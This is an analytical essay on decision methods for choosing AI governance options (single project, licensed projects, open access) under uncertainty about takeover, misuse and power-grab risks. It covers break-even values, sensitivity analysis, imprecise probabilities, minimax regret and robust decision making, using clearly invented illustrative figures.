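Each option is best at one of these weights, and the answer changes where two options tie. Moving from licensed projects to a single project lowers takeover risk by 2 points and misuse risk by 0.2, but raises power-grab risk by 5*s* points. These options tie when 5*s* = 2.2, or *s* = 0.44. Moving from licensed projects to open access raises takeover risk by 2 points and misuse risk by 0.6, but lowers power-grab risk by 3*s* points. These tie when 3*s* = 2.6, or *s* is about 0.87. The single project is therefore best below 0.44, licensed projects between 0.44 and 0.87, and open access above 0.87.

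With a break-even value, people only have to judge whether a power grab would be more or less than 0.44 times as bad as an AI takeover, not exactly how bad it would be. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same method to find the chance of immediate extinction at which a planner would be indifferent between having transformative AI and doing without it. In one case the answer is about 0.0028%, or 1 in 36,000. A break-even value is only as reliable as the inputs held fixed to calculate it. In this example, the tolerable risk rises if AI is assumed to make the economy grow faster and falls if the planner is more averse to risk.

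### Changing one input at a time

Sensitivity analysis means changing an input to see whether the conclusion changes. The one-way version changes a single input and holds the rest fixed.

Suppose *s* is 0.5 and someone thinks the example's takeover chances should all be multiplied by the same factor, *k*. The losses become 8*k* + 6.4 for the single project, 10*k* + 4.1 for licensed projects and 12*k* + 3.2 for open access. The single project has the lowest loss if *k* is above 1.15, open access if it is below 0.45, and licensed projects in between. Someone who puts the takeover risk under licensed projects at 12% instead of 10%, and raises the other two in proportion, should switch to the single project.

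Adding the same amount of risk to every option doesn't change their ranking. If takeover risk were 28%, 30% and 32% instead of 8%, 10% and 12%, every loss would rise by 20 points. So two people can disagree widely about how dangerous AI is and still agree on the policy, provided they agree on how much each policy would change the risk in percentage points.

The probability of a power grab and its weight, *s*, affect the answer only through their product. Doubling all three probabilities has the same effect as doubling *s*, so a dispute about how likely power grabs are can change the answer as easily as one about how bad they are.

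The weight on a misuse catastrophe matters less. With *s* at 0.5, it would have to rise from 0.2 to more than 0.5 before the single project became better than licensed projects, and open access would not be the best option at any weight. For the weight to reach 0.5, about 41% of misuse catastrophes in the earlier invented breakdown would have to end in extinction or permanent collapse, instead of 10%.

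The example's answer changes most easily where the direction of an effect is disputed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry among more firms moves resources towards speed and makes doom more likely if AGI arrives, which supports giving a single project the lowest takeover risk. But a merger might intensify the race with China, which would raise the single project's risk. If its takeover risk rose from 8% to 11%, the single project would lose to licensed projects at every value of *s*. Even at *s* = 0.1, where it looks strongest, it wins only if its takeover risk is below 9.7%.

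### How the thresholds compare with published estimates

Licensed projects stay best while *s* varies by a factor of about two, or *k* by a factor of about 2.6. Published estimates vary far more. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. The upper figure is 48 times the lower one. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a central estimate of about 5% by 2070, but its low-end and high-end inputs give results from about 1% to 40%, or 0.2 to 8 times that estimate. The views on human and AI takeover discussed earlier imply values of *s* from about 0.1 to 1.5.

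Some of this disagreement may be about danger that no option would change, but the published headline figures do not show how much.

The calculation cannot settle the choice while the inputs are this uncertain, but it can show which disagreements matter. In the example, people who accept the probabilities but disagree about the policy probably disagree about whether a human regime would last and how bad it would be. They don't need to settle whether a misuse catastrophe deserves a weight of 0.12 or 0.2, because at *s* = 0.5 licensed projects come out ahead either way.

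### Changing several inputs together

Two small changes can reverse a result that neither would reverse alone. With *s* at 0.5, licensed projects remain best if only one change occurs, whether the takeover chances rise by 10% or the misuse weight rises to 0.35. If both occur, the single project is narrowly better, with 15.5 points to 15.55.

A joint sensitivity analysis looks for such cases by changing several inputs at once. This table shows how the break-even values of *s* move when all the example's takeover chances are multiplied by *k*:

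| *k* | Single project best if *s* is below | Open access best if *s* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 1.64 | 2.87 |

Someone who thinks a power grab would be 1.5 times as bad as an AI takeover should still choose the single project if an AI takeover is four times as likely as in the example.

A high *k* is more plausible with a low *s*, because difficult alignment would make a takeover both more likely and worse. With *k* at 2 and *s* at 0.1, the single project beats licensed projects by 3.7 points. With *k* at 0.5 and *s* at 1.5, open access beats licensed projects by 2.9 points. A compromise that looks best in the middle of the table may therefore appeal to few people whose beliefs about *k* and *s* are consistent with each other.

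Climate economists have long dealt with this problem. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) reviews models that estimate the damage from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. In one family of models, including either long-run economic risk or the risk of a climate tipping point raises the estimate, but including both does not raise it further. An analyst who tested each risk separately and summed the effects would overestimate the damage.

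The Monte Carlo method is another approach. It gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, draws thousands of combinations at random and records the results. Counting how often each option comes out best can mislead. Suppose there is a 60% chance that *s* is 0.1 and a 40% chance that it is 1, with an AI takeover equally bad in both cases. The single project is best in the first case and open access in the second, so the count would never favor licensed projects. But the average weight is 0.46, at which licensed projects have the lowest expected loss, 13.8 points against 13.9 and 15.0 for the other two. They are therefore the best choice for someone who has to decide before finding out which case is true.

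Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns against relying on averages when the inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 30%. The average is about 10%, although the risk is 1% or less in two of the three cases. Someone choosing today should use the average, but the spread is a strong reason to find out which case is true before spending heavily. Cai concludes that sensitivity-testing methods do not give policymakers a "robust and unique solution".

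### Ranges in place of single numbers

An analyst who cannot justify an estimate of exactly 10% may be able to justify a range of 3% to 20%. Philosophers and statisticians call such ranges imprecise probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a person's beliefs to a committee whose members each hold one exact set of probabilities that the evidence allows. The person should prefer one option to another if every member does, but if the members disagree, the beliefs alone do not rank the two. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) also states formally that a range gives the decision-maker only a partial ranking of the options.

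Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares ways to choose with such a range. In his example, a coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 28% and 70%, and a player can choose one of several bets. Four of them are:

| Bet | Gain if heads | Gain if tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Bet B has the highest expected gain if the chance of heads is below 40%, C is best between 40% and two-thirds, and A is best above that. One rule keeps every option that is best for at least one probability in the range, which leaves A, B and C. A more permissive rule drops an option only if a single alternative beats it across the whole range. It also keeps D, because no single bet beats D at every probability. A player who cares only about the lowest expected gain across the range would choose D.

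The same reasoning works for severity weights. Suppose an analyst is confident that *s* is between 0.1 and 0.6. The single project's loss is then between 9.6 and 15.6 points, licensed projects' between 11.3 and 14.8, and open access's between 13.6 and 15.6. Although these ranges overlap, the analyst can drop open access, because its loss is at least 0.8 points higher than licensed projects' at every value of *s* in the range. Comparing the separate ranges would miss this, because it pairs a low *s* for one option with a high *s* for another, and *s* has only one true value.

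Stronger assumptions can rule out more options. If *s* could be anything from 0 to 1, none of the three options can be ruled out. Someone who assumes that most regimes would eventually fall, and so caps *s* at 0.4, can choose the single project outright, but fewer people will accept that assumption. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends exploring this tradeoff openly by trying assumptions of different strengths until there is an acceptable balance between what they prove and how believable they are.

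If an analyst starts with a range of probabilities from 0% to 100%, new evidence can never narrow it, because the evidence shifts the probabilities in the middle but the full range remains. So the analyst has to rule out the extremes at the start.

The philosopher Adam Elga raised another difficulty for imprecise probabilities. A person who knows nothing about a coin is offered two bets, one after the other. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each looks neither better nor worse than refusing, so the person may refuse both, although accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. Defenders reply that some decision rules forbid refusing both, and that trouble with sequences of choices is no reason to claim precise beliefs one does not have.

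The same problem can arise with policy packages. Suppose one measure cuts takeover risk by 2 percentage points and adds 3 to power-grab risk, while another adds 1 to takeover risk and cuts power-grab risk by 4. If *s* could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.5, neither measure is clearly good. Together they cut both risks by 1 point, which is good at any *s*, but a government that voted on them separately might reject both.

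### When no option wins across the range

Each option in the worked example is best for some value of *s* between 0.1 and 1.5, but that doesn't make the options equally good. If two were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. Cutting the single project's power-grab risk from 12% to 11.9% only moves its break-even with licensed projects from *s* = 0.44 to *s* = 0.45, which leaves the choice as unsettled as before.

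Suppose a larger improvement in oversight cut the chance of a power grab under licensed projects from 7% to 5% without raising the other risks. Licensed projects would then be best whenever *s* was between 0.31 and 2.6, instead of between 0.44 and 0.87. Changing an option may therefore be easier than agreeing on *s*. Forethought's analysis of merging AI projects similarly favours working on measures that are good whether there is one project or several, rather than working to bring about a merger.

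Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that suit a range of risk estimates, and they say these should do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay asks why the policies should not also have to be good if the risk is high. The objection is fair, because a policy chosen to look sensible at a negligible risk could be badly inadequate at a 10% risk. Testing policies at both ends of the range avoids this bias toward low estimates, although fewer policies will pass.

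If no improved option is best across the whole range of estimates, the next step is to look for evidence about the input that determines which option is best. A government that has to act before that evidence arrives needs another decision rule, such as one that doesn't require agreed probabilities.

### The charge of false precision

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to using estimates of existential risk from AI in policy at all. They describe subjective probabilities as "feelings dressed up as numbers". An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of a large asteroid from the frequency of small ones. There is no record of similar events or reliable theory for AI takeover. They argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom, for example by banning open models, based on numbers that reasonable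 people can reject.

They also doubt that a good forecasting record makes the numbers trustworthy. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet under a common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. Someone who exaggerates rare disasters can therefore have an excellent record on ordinary questions.

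The best evidence for using numerical probabilities comes from shorter-term forecasts. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 forecasts of world events to see how much accuracy was lost. Rounding to two categories, roughly "likely" and "unlikely", increased the average error score by 31%, and rounding to three increased it by 12%. Rounding to the seven verbal categories that US intelligence agencies use increased it by less than 1% on average, but by about 6% for superforecasters.

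These forecasts were for 76 days ahead on average, so they show little about AI takeover over decades. But they are evidence against the claim that detailed probabilities about complex political events are always an illusion. Friedman and colleagues also show the harm vague words can do. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of toppling Fidel Castro at about 30%, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took as encouragement.

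Rough categories can also erase the differences that a choice depends on. Lewis notes that rounding errors carry forward when estimates are multiplied (*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, 2023). If every probability in the worked example is rounded to the nearest 5%, licensed projects and open access become identical, and the single project's break-even with them falls from 0.44 to 0.2. Lewis prefers to give an exact figure and state its resilience, meaning how much it might change with further research.

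*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) supports parts of both positions. Manski, an economist, argues that words alone cannot resolve a tradeoff. A doctor choosing between aggressive treatment and watchful waiting has to know how large the benefits and side effects are. But Manski also criticises "incredible certitude", his term for exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can defend. In one form of it, two sides make contradictory predictions and each presents its own as certain. He recommends reporting the range of predictions that believable assumptions allow.

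For the three AI risks, explicit numbers are most useful for finding break-even values. A government that refuses to estimate anything still has to choose between a single project, licensing and open access, and its choice implies some view of *s*. Writing the figures down lets critics challenge that view. But when the break-even values fall well inside the range of reasonable opinion, as they do in the example, Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint still applies, because the choice of estimate determines the policy and giving the estimate to two decimal places can hide this.

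*a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a Metaculus employee's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, defends forecasts as a way to hold people to account, because a track record shows who has predicted AI progress well. That works for milestones that arrive within a few years but helps much less with choosing *s*.

### Small chances of vast losses

One extreme outcome can also dominate the expected loss. Suppose an analyst adds an outcome a million times worse than an AI takeover and gives it a 0.001% chance under licensed projects and a 0.002% chance under a single project. This adds 1,000 points to the expected loss of licensed projects and 2,000 to that of a single project. These amounts outweigh every other figure in the example, so the ranking depends on a difference of 0.001 percentage points that nobody could measure.

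Narayanan and Kapoor think some people are convinced that AI risk should come before everything else because of reasoning like Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. The comparison is strongest when someone multiplies a tiny probability by the number of people who might ever live. It is weaker for risks of several per cent, which people routinely insure against. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, even if no future lives are counted. In that case, the dispute is about whether the 1% is credible.

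Ignoring all probabilities below some threshold would stop tiny chances from dominating, but it would also miss risks that are small individually and large in total. A thousand separate dangers with a 0.001% chance each add up to about 1%, and an analyst using the threshold could ignore every one of them. Capping the severity weight avoids that problem, though the cap is a value judgement. Someone who thinks a future of mass torture is far worse than extinction will object to any cap that gives the two about the same weight.

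A small chance that AI destroys a vast future supports guarding against AI takeover, and a small chance of a ruler who tortures people on a vast scale supports guarding against power grabs. An analyst who includes one of these extreme outcomes should include the other, then run the comparison again without either. If the ranking changes, the choice depends on guesses about these outcomes, and the analyst should say so next to the total.

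## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be agreed

A government may have to choose between a single project, licensed projects and open access while its advisers still disagree about *s*, the weight of a power grab. If they agreed on how likely each value of *s* was, they could average over the values. If they can't agree on that, they face deep uncertainty. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term when the people involved do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to consequences and how likely those consequences are.

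Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe W. E. Walker and colleagues' scale of uncertainty. Someone who knows the odds of each outcome has statistical uncertainty. Someone who can list the possible outcomes but cannot give any of them a probability has scenario uncertainty. Someone who understands the situation too poorly to make a sound list is in recognised ignorance. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a further level for people who can defend a range of probabilities but no exact figure. An adviser who can say only that *s* might be 0.1, 0.5 or 1 has scenario uncertainty.

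British energy planners have a similar problem. They must decide how much electricity capacity to build without knowing whether homes will switch to hydrogen heating or electric heat pumps. In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) see no reasonable way to assign probabilities to these futures, because the outcome depends on later government decisions, new technology and public attitudes.

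### Four rules applied to the worked example

The table gives the worked example's invented losses, in points. A state is one way the world might turn out, here a value of *s*. The figure in brackets is the regret, which is an option's loss minus the best option's loss in that state.

| Option | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single project | 9.6 (0) | 14.4 (0.3) | 20.4 (3.2) | 3.2 |
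| Licensed projects | 11.3 (1.7) | 14.1 (0) | 17.6 (0.4) | **1.7** |
| Open access | 13.6 (4.0) | 15.2 (1.1) | 17.2 (0) | 4.0 |

One rule is to give the states probabilities anyway. With 60% on *s* = 0.1 and 20% on each of the other two states, the single project has the lowest average loss, (0.6 × 9.6) + (0.2 × 14.4) + (0.2 × 20.4) = 12.7 points, compared with 13.1 for licensed projects and 14.6 for open access. With equal weights, licensed projects have the lowest average loss, at 14.3 points, compared with 14.8 for the single project.

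The result of equal weighting depends on which values somebody listed, so it is less neutral than it looks. If an adviser adds 0.2 and 0.3 to the list, the average *s* falls from 0.53 to 0.42, and the single project becomes the best option again, even though nobody has learned anything new about power grabs.

A worst-case rule selects the option whose largest possible loss is smallest, without using probabilities. Here that option is open access, with a largest loss of 17.2 points. Every option's loss rises with *s*, so anyone who follows this rule here is acting as if *s* were certain to be 1.

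A worst-case rule can also let a state that is bad under every policy determine the choice. Suppose the advisers add a state in which alignment fails under any policy, and the losses are 60.0 points for the single project, 60.2 for licensed projects and 60.4 for open access. The rule now selects the single project because its loss in that state is 0.2 points lower than the next best, although its loss is 3.2 points higher than that of open access when *s* is 1.

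Minimax regret avoids this error. In the disaster state the regrets are only 0, 0.2 and 0.4, so they do not affect the choice. The rule selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is licensed projects. A government that chooses licensed projects does at most 1.7 points worse than it could have done, whichever of the listed values of *s* is true.

The last rule sets a ceiling and rejects any option that might exceed it. A ceiling of 18 points excludes only the single project, which reaches 20.4. Licensed projects and open access both pass, so the government needs another reason to choose between them.

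Three of the four rules therefore each favour a different option, and the fourth, a ceiling, leaves two options open. Choosing a rule is partly a judgement about how much caution a government owes its citizens, which the figures in the table cannot settle.

### How minimax regret developed

The statistician Abraham Wald studied the worst-case rule in a 1950 book. Leonard Savage reviewed the book the next year, objected that looking only at the worst states was too pessimistic, and suggested comparing regrets instead. The economist Charles Manski has been the main advocate of comparing regrets in recent decades. He favors it because an option's largest regret measures how far it could fall short of the best choice.

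Manski and Jeff Dominitz set out the rule in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. If *w(c, s)* is the welfare that option *c* brings in state *s*, the rule is to choose the *c* that minimises

max over *s* of [ max over *d* of *w(d, s)* − *w(c, s)* ]

where *d* runs over all the available options. In this formula *s* stands for any state, not only the weight of a power grab.

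They have used the rule for election polls. In a May 2024 estimate, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had responded. If a pollster assumes nothing about the people who did not respond, Trump's true support could be anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. A larger poll with the same response rate would not narrow that range. The pollster can narrow it only by making assumptions about the nonrespondents, and must justify each one.

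In the paper, Dominitz and Manski ask whether AI systems will handle missing data better than people do, and they doubt that current methods will. Despite its title, the paper does not use minimax regret to choose an AI policy. But they stress that nobody can observe the results of an option not taken, so even decades later a government could only estimate its regret over the AI policy it chose.

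Planners often call the rule "least worst regret". National Grid, which ran Britain's electricity system, used it in its yearly review of which network reinforcements to start. Anderson and Zachary think the rule appeals to public bodies because it is cautious and because it is a clear-cut procedure without probabilities, which lets officials use it without seeming to favour particular firms.

Anderson and Zachary also compared minimax regret with the worst-case rule in a small simulation. They drew random costs between 0 and 1 for three options in two equally likely states. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. This improvement is only about 4% and comes from random numbers, so it is weak evidence about real policies.

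### A test on climate policy

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, applied the rule on a much larger scale. Economists disagree about which models of climate and the economy to trust, so the team built 100 by combining different published projections of population and growth, climate models, estimates of the damage from warming and assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions.

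For each version, they calculated the emissions policy that would be best if that version were true. They then tested each of the 100 policies in all 100 versions and recorded the regret. The minimax-regret policy ends net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. Under that policy, peak warming ranged from 1.8°C to 2.6°C across the versions, compared with 1.8°C to 5°C across all 10,000 combinations of policy and version.

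The rule favoured fast cuts because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused four times as much regret on average as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and up to 15 times as much in the worst cases. Most of the difference came from versions in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

The team compared this result with the policy that is best on average if all 100 versions are equally likely, which reaches zero emissions nearly 30 years later. But the policy with the lowest average regret also reaches zero in 2050, so they conclude that the case for fast cuts does not depend much on judging policies by their largest regret.

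The second comparison is puzzling, however, because average regret and average loss differ only by a constant. As Anderson and Zachary point out, they therefore rank any set of options in the same order. The policy with the lowest average regret should resemble the one that is best on average, yet the two reach zero emissions almost 30 years apart. Rennels and colleagues optimised the equal-probability policy separately and did not include it among the 100 candidates. Part of the gap may come from how they built the candidates, in which case aversion to regret explains less of it than they suggest.

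They also never let a policy change once it was chosen, so nobody in the model can respond to new information. They left out some deep uncertainties, such as climate tipping points.

In the worked example, the possible mistakes are closer in size than in the climate case. The largest possible regret is 3.2 points for the single project and 4.0 for open access, so the rule favours the option in between. If someone showed that one mistake was 15 times as bad as the other, minimax regret would probably favour an option near the end opposite the worse mistake, as it did for climate. The climate team could also build its states from published models. Nothing comparable exists for power grabs, and the values 0.1, 0.5 and 1 are illustrative.

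### How an option nobody wants can change the answer

Regret measures each option against the best one available in each state, so it depends on the full list of options. Suppose there are two states, and option X brings losses of 5 and 10 while option Y brings 12 and 0. X's largest regret is 10 and Y's is 7, so the rule picks Y. Adding option Z, with losses of 0 and 30, changes the choice to X. Z is the best option in the first state, so it raises Y's regret there from 7 to 12, while X's largest regret is still 10. Z has this effect even though the rule would never pick it, since its own largest regret is 30.

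Minimax regret can reverse the ranking of two options when a third becomes available, which most people would find odd. A diner who prefers fish to chicken should not switch to chicken on learning that the kitchen also serves liver. Decision theorists call this principle the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Savage's critics noticed early on that minimax regret violates it.

It also lets advocates manipulate the result. Anderson and Zachary prove that adding a suitable extra option can make any option win, provided that option is the single best in at least one state. Suppose a supporter of the single project adds a fourth option to the worked example, an AI project under secret military command, with invented chances of 4% for AI takeover, 1% for a misuse catastrophe and 30% for a power grab. Its loss is then 4.2 + 30*s*.

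| Option | Regret at *s* = 0.1 | Regret at *s* = 0.5 | Regret at *s* = 1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single project | 2.4 | 0.3 | 3.2 | **3.2** |
| Licensed projects | 4.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| Open access | 6.4 | 1.1 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Military project | 0 | 5.1 | 17.0 | 17.0 |

The single project now wins, although its own risks have not changed and hardly anyone would choose the military project.

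One possible fix is to compare each option with the median option in each state instead of the best one. Anderson and Zachary note that extreme options affect the median less. Licensed projects would then still win with the military project on the list. But if the supporter listed two variants of the military project, the median would shift enough for the single project to win again.

Another reply is that the dependence is reasonable. If the military project really were available and *s* were 0.1, a government that chose licensing would have missed a much better result, and that loss matters. Some theorists have accepted the dependence and worked out which principles lead to minimax regret. One of these principles is that adding an option can change the choice only if, in some state, the new option is better than every existing one. The reply is convincing only if the government could actually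 adopt the extra option, so an analyst should fix the list of options, and justify each entry, before calculating any regrets.

One of the rule's two related weaknesses is that its pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. For example, if three options have losses of (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) in three states, the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third.

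The other weakness is that minimising the largest regret can lead a government to adopt different measures depending on whether it judges them separately or together. Suppose adopting a safeguard brings a regret of 3 if it turns out to be unnecessary, and going without it brings a regret of 4 if it turns out to be necessary. A government considering that safeguard alone would adopt it, because 3 is the smaller regret. Now suppose there are two such safeguards, and either both are necessary or neither is. The largest possible regret is 8 with neither safeguard, 6 with both and 4 with just one. A government that judged them together would therefore adopt only one, although it would have adopted both if it had judged each separately.

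These problems are hard to avoid without bringing probabilities back. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with at least three options, any rule that ranks them smoothly by their regrets and ignores irrelevant alternatives amounts to minimising expected loss under some set of probabilities. Savage, who proposed the regret rule in 1951, reached a related conclusion in 1954. He showed that anyone who follows his principles for rational choice acts as if they had probabilities in mind.

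### How the choice of states brings probabilities back

A rule without probabilities still needs a list of states, and leaving a state off the list has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. In the worked example, each option's largest regret occurs at one end of the range, *s* = 0.1 or *s* = 1, so the middle value could be removed without changing the result.

If the lowest value of *s* stays at 0.1, minimax regret selects licensed projects as long as the highest value is between about 0.78 and 2.2. It selects the single project if the analyst thinks *s* could not exceed 0.7, and open access if the analyst allows for values up to 2.5, perhaps because a cruel ruler might be far worse than AI takeover.

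Anderson and Zachary find the same pattern in general. They show that when a planner chooses amounts, such as how much to spend on each of two programmes, at most three scenarios determine the answer under fairly common conditions, however many the planner studied. With *n* amounts to choose, the limit is *n* + 1. In their view, minimax rules often replace an arbitrary set of probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

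Dominitz and Manski also accept that the choice can vary markedly with the states an analyst includes. They say an analyst can err by ruling out states without good evidence, or by ignoring credible information and including too many. They offer no formula for a realistic list.

Still, people may find it easier to agree on a range than on probabilities within it. Advisers who could not agree on 60/20/20 might all accept that *s* could be as low as 0.1 and that its upper limit is somewhere between 1 and 2. In this example, that would be enough for minimax regret to favour licensed projects.

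Partial agreement about probabilities can help too. Anderson and Zachary describe a method in which planners agree on some limits to the probabilities, then guard against the worst set within those limits. Suppose the advisers agree only that each of the three values of *s* has at least a 20% chance. For each option, the analyst puts the remaining 40% on the state in which that option does worst. The expected losses are then 17.0 points for the single project, 15.6 for licensed projects and 16.1 for open access. The pure worst-case rule favoured open access, but under these limits the choice changes to licensed projects.

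All these calculations assume that the government's choice does not affect which state is true. Anderson and Zachary make the same assumption and acknowledge that real decisions can be self-reinforcing. Choosing a single project might make the assumption false, because a ruler who seized the country's only advanced AI project could be harder to remove than one who seized one of five. The analyst would then need a separate value of *s* for each option.

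### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, or RDM, puts less weight on a final decision rule and more on improving the options. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed it at RAND around 2000. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert 2019) describes its purpose as using computers to make better decisions rather than better predictions. A robust strategy does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures.

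RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four steps:

1. **Structure the decision.** Agree on the options, the goals and the factors that nobody can predict.
2. **Generate cases.** Use a computer model to run every option through a large number of possible futures.
3. **Discover scenarios.** Search the results for the conditions under which an option fails.
4. **Analyse the tradeoffs.** Decide whether protection against those conditions is worth its cost, or return to the first step with a better option.

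Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate the method with a study from 2000, in which David Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should add subsidies for clean technology to a carbon tax. They compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of both in a model of many different energy users. Some of the model's inputs were well known, such as the pre-industrial concentration of carbon dioxide, but others had only a plausible range. There were too many combinations of input values to test, so a search program found 1,611 that represented the rest, and the analysts then concentrated on the five inputs that mattered most to the decision.

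They measured each strategy by its regret in every future. The combined policy could do better than a tax alone if energy users had different preferences and if the new technology became cheaper with scale or people learned about it by using it. They also compared the policies across a range of probabilities. The combination was preferable whenever the chances of severe climate damage and of these learning and scale effects were both moderate or large, so a government could use the finding without exact figures. Finally, they searched the full range of inputs for cases that would overturn the advice.

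We can try a small version on the worked example by varying *s* from 0.1 to 1.5, multiplying all the takeover chances by a factor *k*, and counting an option as a failure if it is more than 2 points worse than the best one. The single project fails when *s* is above 0.60 if *k* is 0.5, above 0.84 if *k* is 1, and above 1.24 if *k* is 2. It is therefore weakest in futures where power grabs are bad and takeover is not especially likely.

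The next step is to look for a better option. Suppose stronger oversight could cut the single project's chance of a power grab from 12% to 9% without changing the other risks. The single project's loss would then be 8.4 + 9*s*. Across the three original values of *s*, its largest regret would be 0.2, while that of licensed projects would rise to 2.0. The debate would then be about whether anyone can design such oversight rather than about the value of *s*. Forethought researchers who studied a merger had seen no reliable plan for it.

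This is the method's main advantage over a fixed rule. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, makes a similar point about flood defences, where a first round of analysis might suggest a wall design that nobody had considered. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that there is also a political benefit, because experts, officials and the public can repair a conversation that has broken down by examining many models together.

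RDM does not remove the earlier objections. Someone still chooses the ranges, and if the model omits an important effect, that effect will be missing from all of its thousands of futures. Measuring robustness by regret also makes the result depend on which options are listed, although analysts who keep revising the list are more likely to notice this. The analysis may end with several reasonable strategies. Lempert and colleagues have written that "RDM does not determine the best strategy", and they leave the remaining tradeoffs to the people in charge.

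### Choosing what is good enough

Many supporters of RDM recommend robust satisficing for that final choice. To satisfice is to accept something good enough without looking for the best. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that delivers it in the widest set of circumstances. The ceiling of 18 points is a simple version of this method.

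Mogensen and Thorstad consider two challenges to this approach. One concerns the phrase "the widest set of circumstances". To decide which of two sets is wider, an analyst has to measure them, and the measure may work just like the probabilities that were supposed to be unavailable.

The worked example shows how this can happen. Suppose licensing is politically impossible, *s* could be anything from 0.1 to 1.5, and an option is good enough if it is within 2 points of the better one. The single project is good enough when *s* is between 0.1 and 0.85, and open access when *s* is between 0.35 and 1.5. Open access has the wider range if width is the difference between the endpoints (1.15 against 0.75), but the single project does if width is their ratio (8.5 against about 4.3). Both measures are natural for a quantity like *s*, and nothing in the example favours either.

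Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that this challenge may be answerable. It does not arise when one option is good enough everywhere, because that option is robust under any measure. For example, if licensing is possible after all, licensed projects stay within 2 points of the best option for every *s* from 0.1 to 1.5, so nobody has to compare the widths of ranges.

The other challenge is to explain why anyone should settle for a good enough outcome. A decision-maker who cares about robustness could look for the most robust option and still prefer better outcomes to acceptable ones. Mogensen and Thorstad defend satisficing by analogy with approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most votes wins. Robust satisficing can work the same way, with each state counting as one vote for every option whose result is good enough in that state.

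With the 2-point standard, licensed projects get three approvals, one each at *s* = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, while the single project and open access get two each. An advantage of approval voting is that a candidate with broad support can beat one whom a few voters love. Its weakness here is that each state gets one vote whether it is likely or far-fetched, so the result again depends on which states are listed.

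The outcome can also depend on where the standard is set. Licensed projects and open access both pass in every state if the ceiling is 18 points, but only open access does if it is 17.4, because licensed projects reach 17.6 when *s* is 1. Someone who set the ceiling after seeing the losses could choose the winner. The standard is easier to defend if it comes from outside the calculation, such as a limit on catastrophic risk that a legislature set beforehand.

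### Use in AI policy

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published study that ranks AI policies by minimax regret or puts them through a full RDM analysis. One could exist in a field that rarely cites this literature, but the closest work does neither.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) treats AI regulation as a problem of deep uncertainty and compares it with climate policy, financial regulation and public health. It recommends that governments adjust their rules quickly as conditions change, set risk thresholds suited to complex systems, and be able to act early and on a large scale. These recommendations describe qualities of a good policy but do not rank one policy against another.

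The RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) come close to a robust strategy without using a formal rule. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they argue that the United States should give priority to measures that avoid strategic disaster on the path to AGI, whatever course AI takes, and should keep as many long-term options open as possible. They do not present this as a way to win the race or restrict the pace of progress. Putting disaster avoidance first resembles a worst-case rule applied to geopolitics. Someone who thinks the pace of development is itself the main danger may find the strategy incomplete.

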